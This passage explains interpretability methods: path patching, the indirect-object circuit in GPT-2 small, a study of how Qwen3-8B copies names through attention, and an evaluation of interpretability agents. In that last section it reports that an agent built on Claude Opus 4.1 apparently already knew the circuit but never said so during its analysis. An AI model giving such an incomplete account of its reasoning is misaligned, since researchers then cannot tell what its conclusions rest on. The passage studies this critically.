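The fourth experiment is to find the component that reads the signal. Path patching from the head into the queries, keys and values of each later head shows where the output has its effect and which kind of composition the later heads use. If no reader is found, a successful patch may be working through a dormant route, as the trained direction in GPT-2 small's layer-8 MLP apparently did.

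Finally, the experimenter should repeat the tests on other prompts, since a head's role may change with the template. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentions "Mary" again, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. Adding a sentence about "John" instead gave 3.64, so extra text alone didn't cause the drop. With two mentions of "Mary", the S-inhibition heads attended to her second mention as well as to the giver, which never happens in the original task. Wang and colleagues say their analysis doesn't cover this behaviour.

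A linear probe can't replace any of these steps. It may find information that no later head reads, and a probe trained on the activations at a token doesn't show which head wrote the information. Probes also need an untrained model as a baseline. They are most useful for suggesting a direction to patch.

### Attending to a name without storing it

In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a case in which attention mostly doesn't pass on the attended token's content. They gave Qwen3-8B short prompts that contain a name and ask for it back, such as "Here is a fact: Einstein is my friend", followed by a question about the friend's name. They used 100 names in five templates and studied the other words in the prompt, which they call context tokens. These words can attend to "Einstein" before the model answers.

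To remove one attention route, He and colleagues set its weight to zero after the softmax, the step that makes a head's weights add up to 1. This left the weights on all other tokens unchanged. Blocking the route before the softmax would have raised those weights, and the increase could have caused any damage.

They first stopped the context tokens from attending to the name but let the final token attend to everything. Even with direct access to the name, the model often failed to copy it. Almost half the time it gave another form of the same name, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two templates it also gave many wrong answers, including "Mouse" for "Nobel" in a list that contained both words.

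To test whether the context tokens hold a copy of the name, He and colleagues let them attend to the name but stopped the final token from doing so. If the context tokens had stored the name, the final token could have retrieved it from them, but almost all the answers were wrong.

One exception was that the number of correct answers rose substantially when the prompt described Einstein as "a physicist", although the description also fits Newton. Wrong descriptions didn't help, and "a human" made little difference, so some closely related words seem to absorb part of the name's information.

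In the two templates with the most wrong answers, the final token's attention to the name fell sharply in late layers once the context tokens could no longer attend to the name. Restoring that attention brought back the right person in almost every case, though not always the exact name. In these templates, the information the context tokens collect seems to help later heads attend to the name. Attention changed little or not at all in the other three templates, so something else must explain why the model lost the exact wording there.

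The result concerns tokens and whole layers, and He and colleagues did not trace the signal to individual heads or establish what it contains. Their retrieval test also detects only what the final token can read, so it could miss a name that a context token holds in a form the model's later heads don't use to retrieve an answer. Even so, the two experiments together are more informative than a probe, because they show that attention to the name matters and that the model usually can't recover the name from the tokens that attended to it.

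### When automated agents write the labels

Running all these tests by hand is slow, and some researchers now give the work to AI agents. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describes an agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, that proposes hypotheses about one head at a time and runs experiments to test them. It can inspect attention patterns, patch activations and project a head's output onto the vocabulary. A second version received a fixed batch of results and had to explain the head in one pass.

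The study tested both on six published circuits, including the names task in GPT-2 small and the seven-box task in Llama-7B. A judge model, GPT-5, matched each explanation to one of the roles that the human researchers had described. One score counted the explanations of single heads that the judge matched to the right role, and a second counted the correct matches for the groups of heads that the system had formed. A third compared the membership of those groups with the published ones, without using the judge.

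Both versions came fairly close to the published answers. The agent averaged 14.2 tool calls per component but did about as well as the single pass. But the scoring assumes that the published roles are right.

Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but on 150 samples of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. In the seven-box circuit, the 40 value fetchers supposedly attend to the right object and copy it, but only 12 attend most strongly to that object in more than half of the examples. Head 24.5 does so in 17% of examples, and its output most favours a wrong object from the list in 66%. An agent that accurately reported this behaviour could lose points for disagreeing with the label.

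Another problem is that the systems may already have known the circuit. When asked directly, Claude Opus 4.1 listed the heads of the names circuit and their roles, although it never mentioned recognising the task during its analysis. Both systems' scores fell when more than about 70% of the experimental results were scrambled, so the systems were using at least some of the evidence. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled the circuit, but it wrongly said that the S-inhibition heads directly lower the subject's logit. That is closer to what head 10.7 does than to what Wang and colleagues found the S-inhibition heads do.

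The agent's most relevant error concerns name mover 9.9. The agent correctly reported that the head attends to the person who isn't giving and promotes that name. But because patching didn't transfer specific names, the agent also concluded that the head encodes "positional/structural information rather than semantic identity". Wang and colleagues' copy score of over 95% is evidence against this. A failed transfer from one head is weak evidence in a model where other heads compensate, and the agent had no experiment in which a position signal would predict a different answer from a name signal. A judge that only has to choose the closest published role could still match the agent's explanation to "name mover", even though the explanation is wrong about what the head sends.

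The study proposes a check that needs no human labels. It exchanges the QK circuits of two heads and, separately, their OV circuits, and measures how far the model's predictions move each time. The distance between the heads is the average of the two results:

$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions before and after the exchange. Distances should be small between heads in the same group and large between heads in different groups. On a scale from −1 to 1, the published groups for the names task in GPT-2 small scored 0.21, the agent's groups averaged 0.03, and random groups averaged −0.28. In four of the five tasks with results, groupings that scored better also tended to agree more with the published ones.

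Two heads that attend to the same token but send different things would have a small QK distance and a large OV distance, so averaging the two could make the heads look moderately similar. Reporting the distances separately would expose such pairs, but finding out what each head sends would still take patching experiments.
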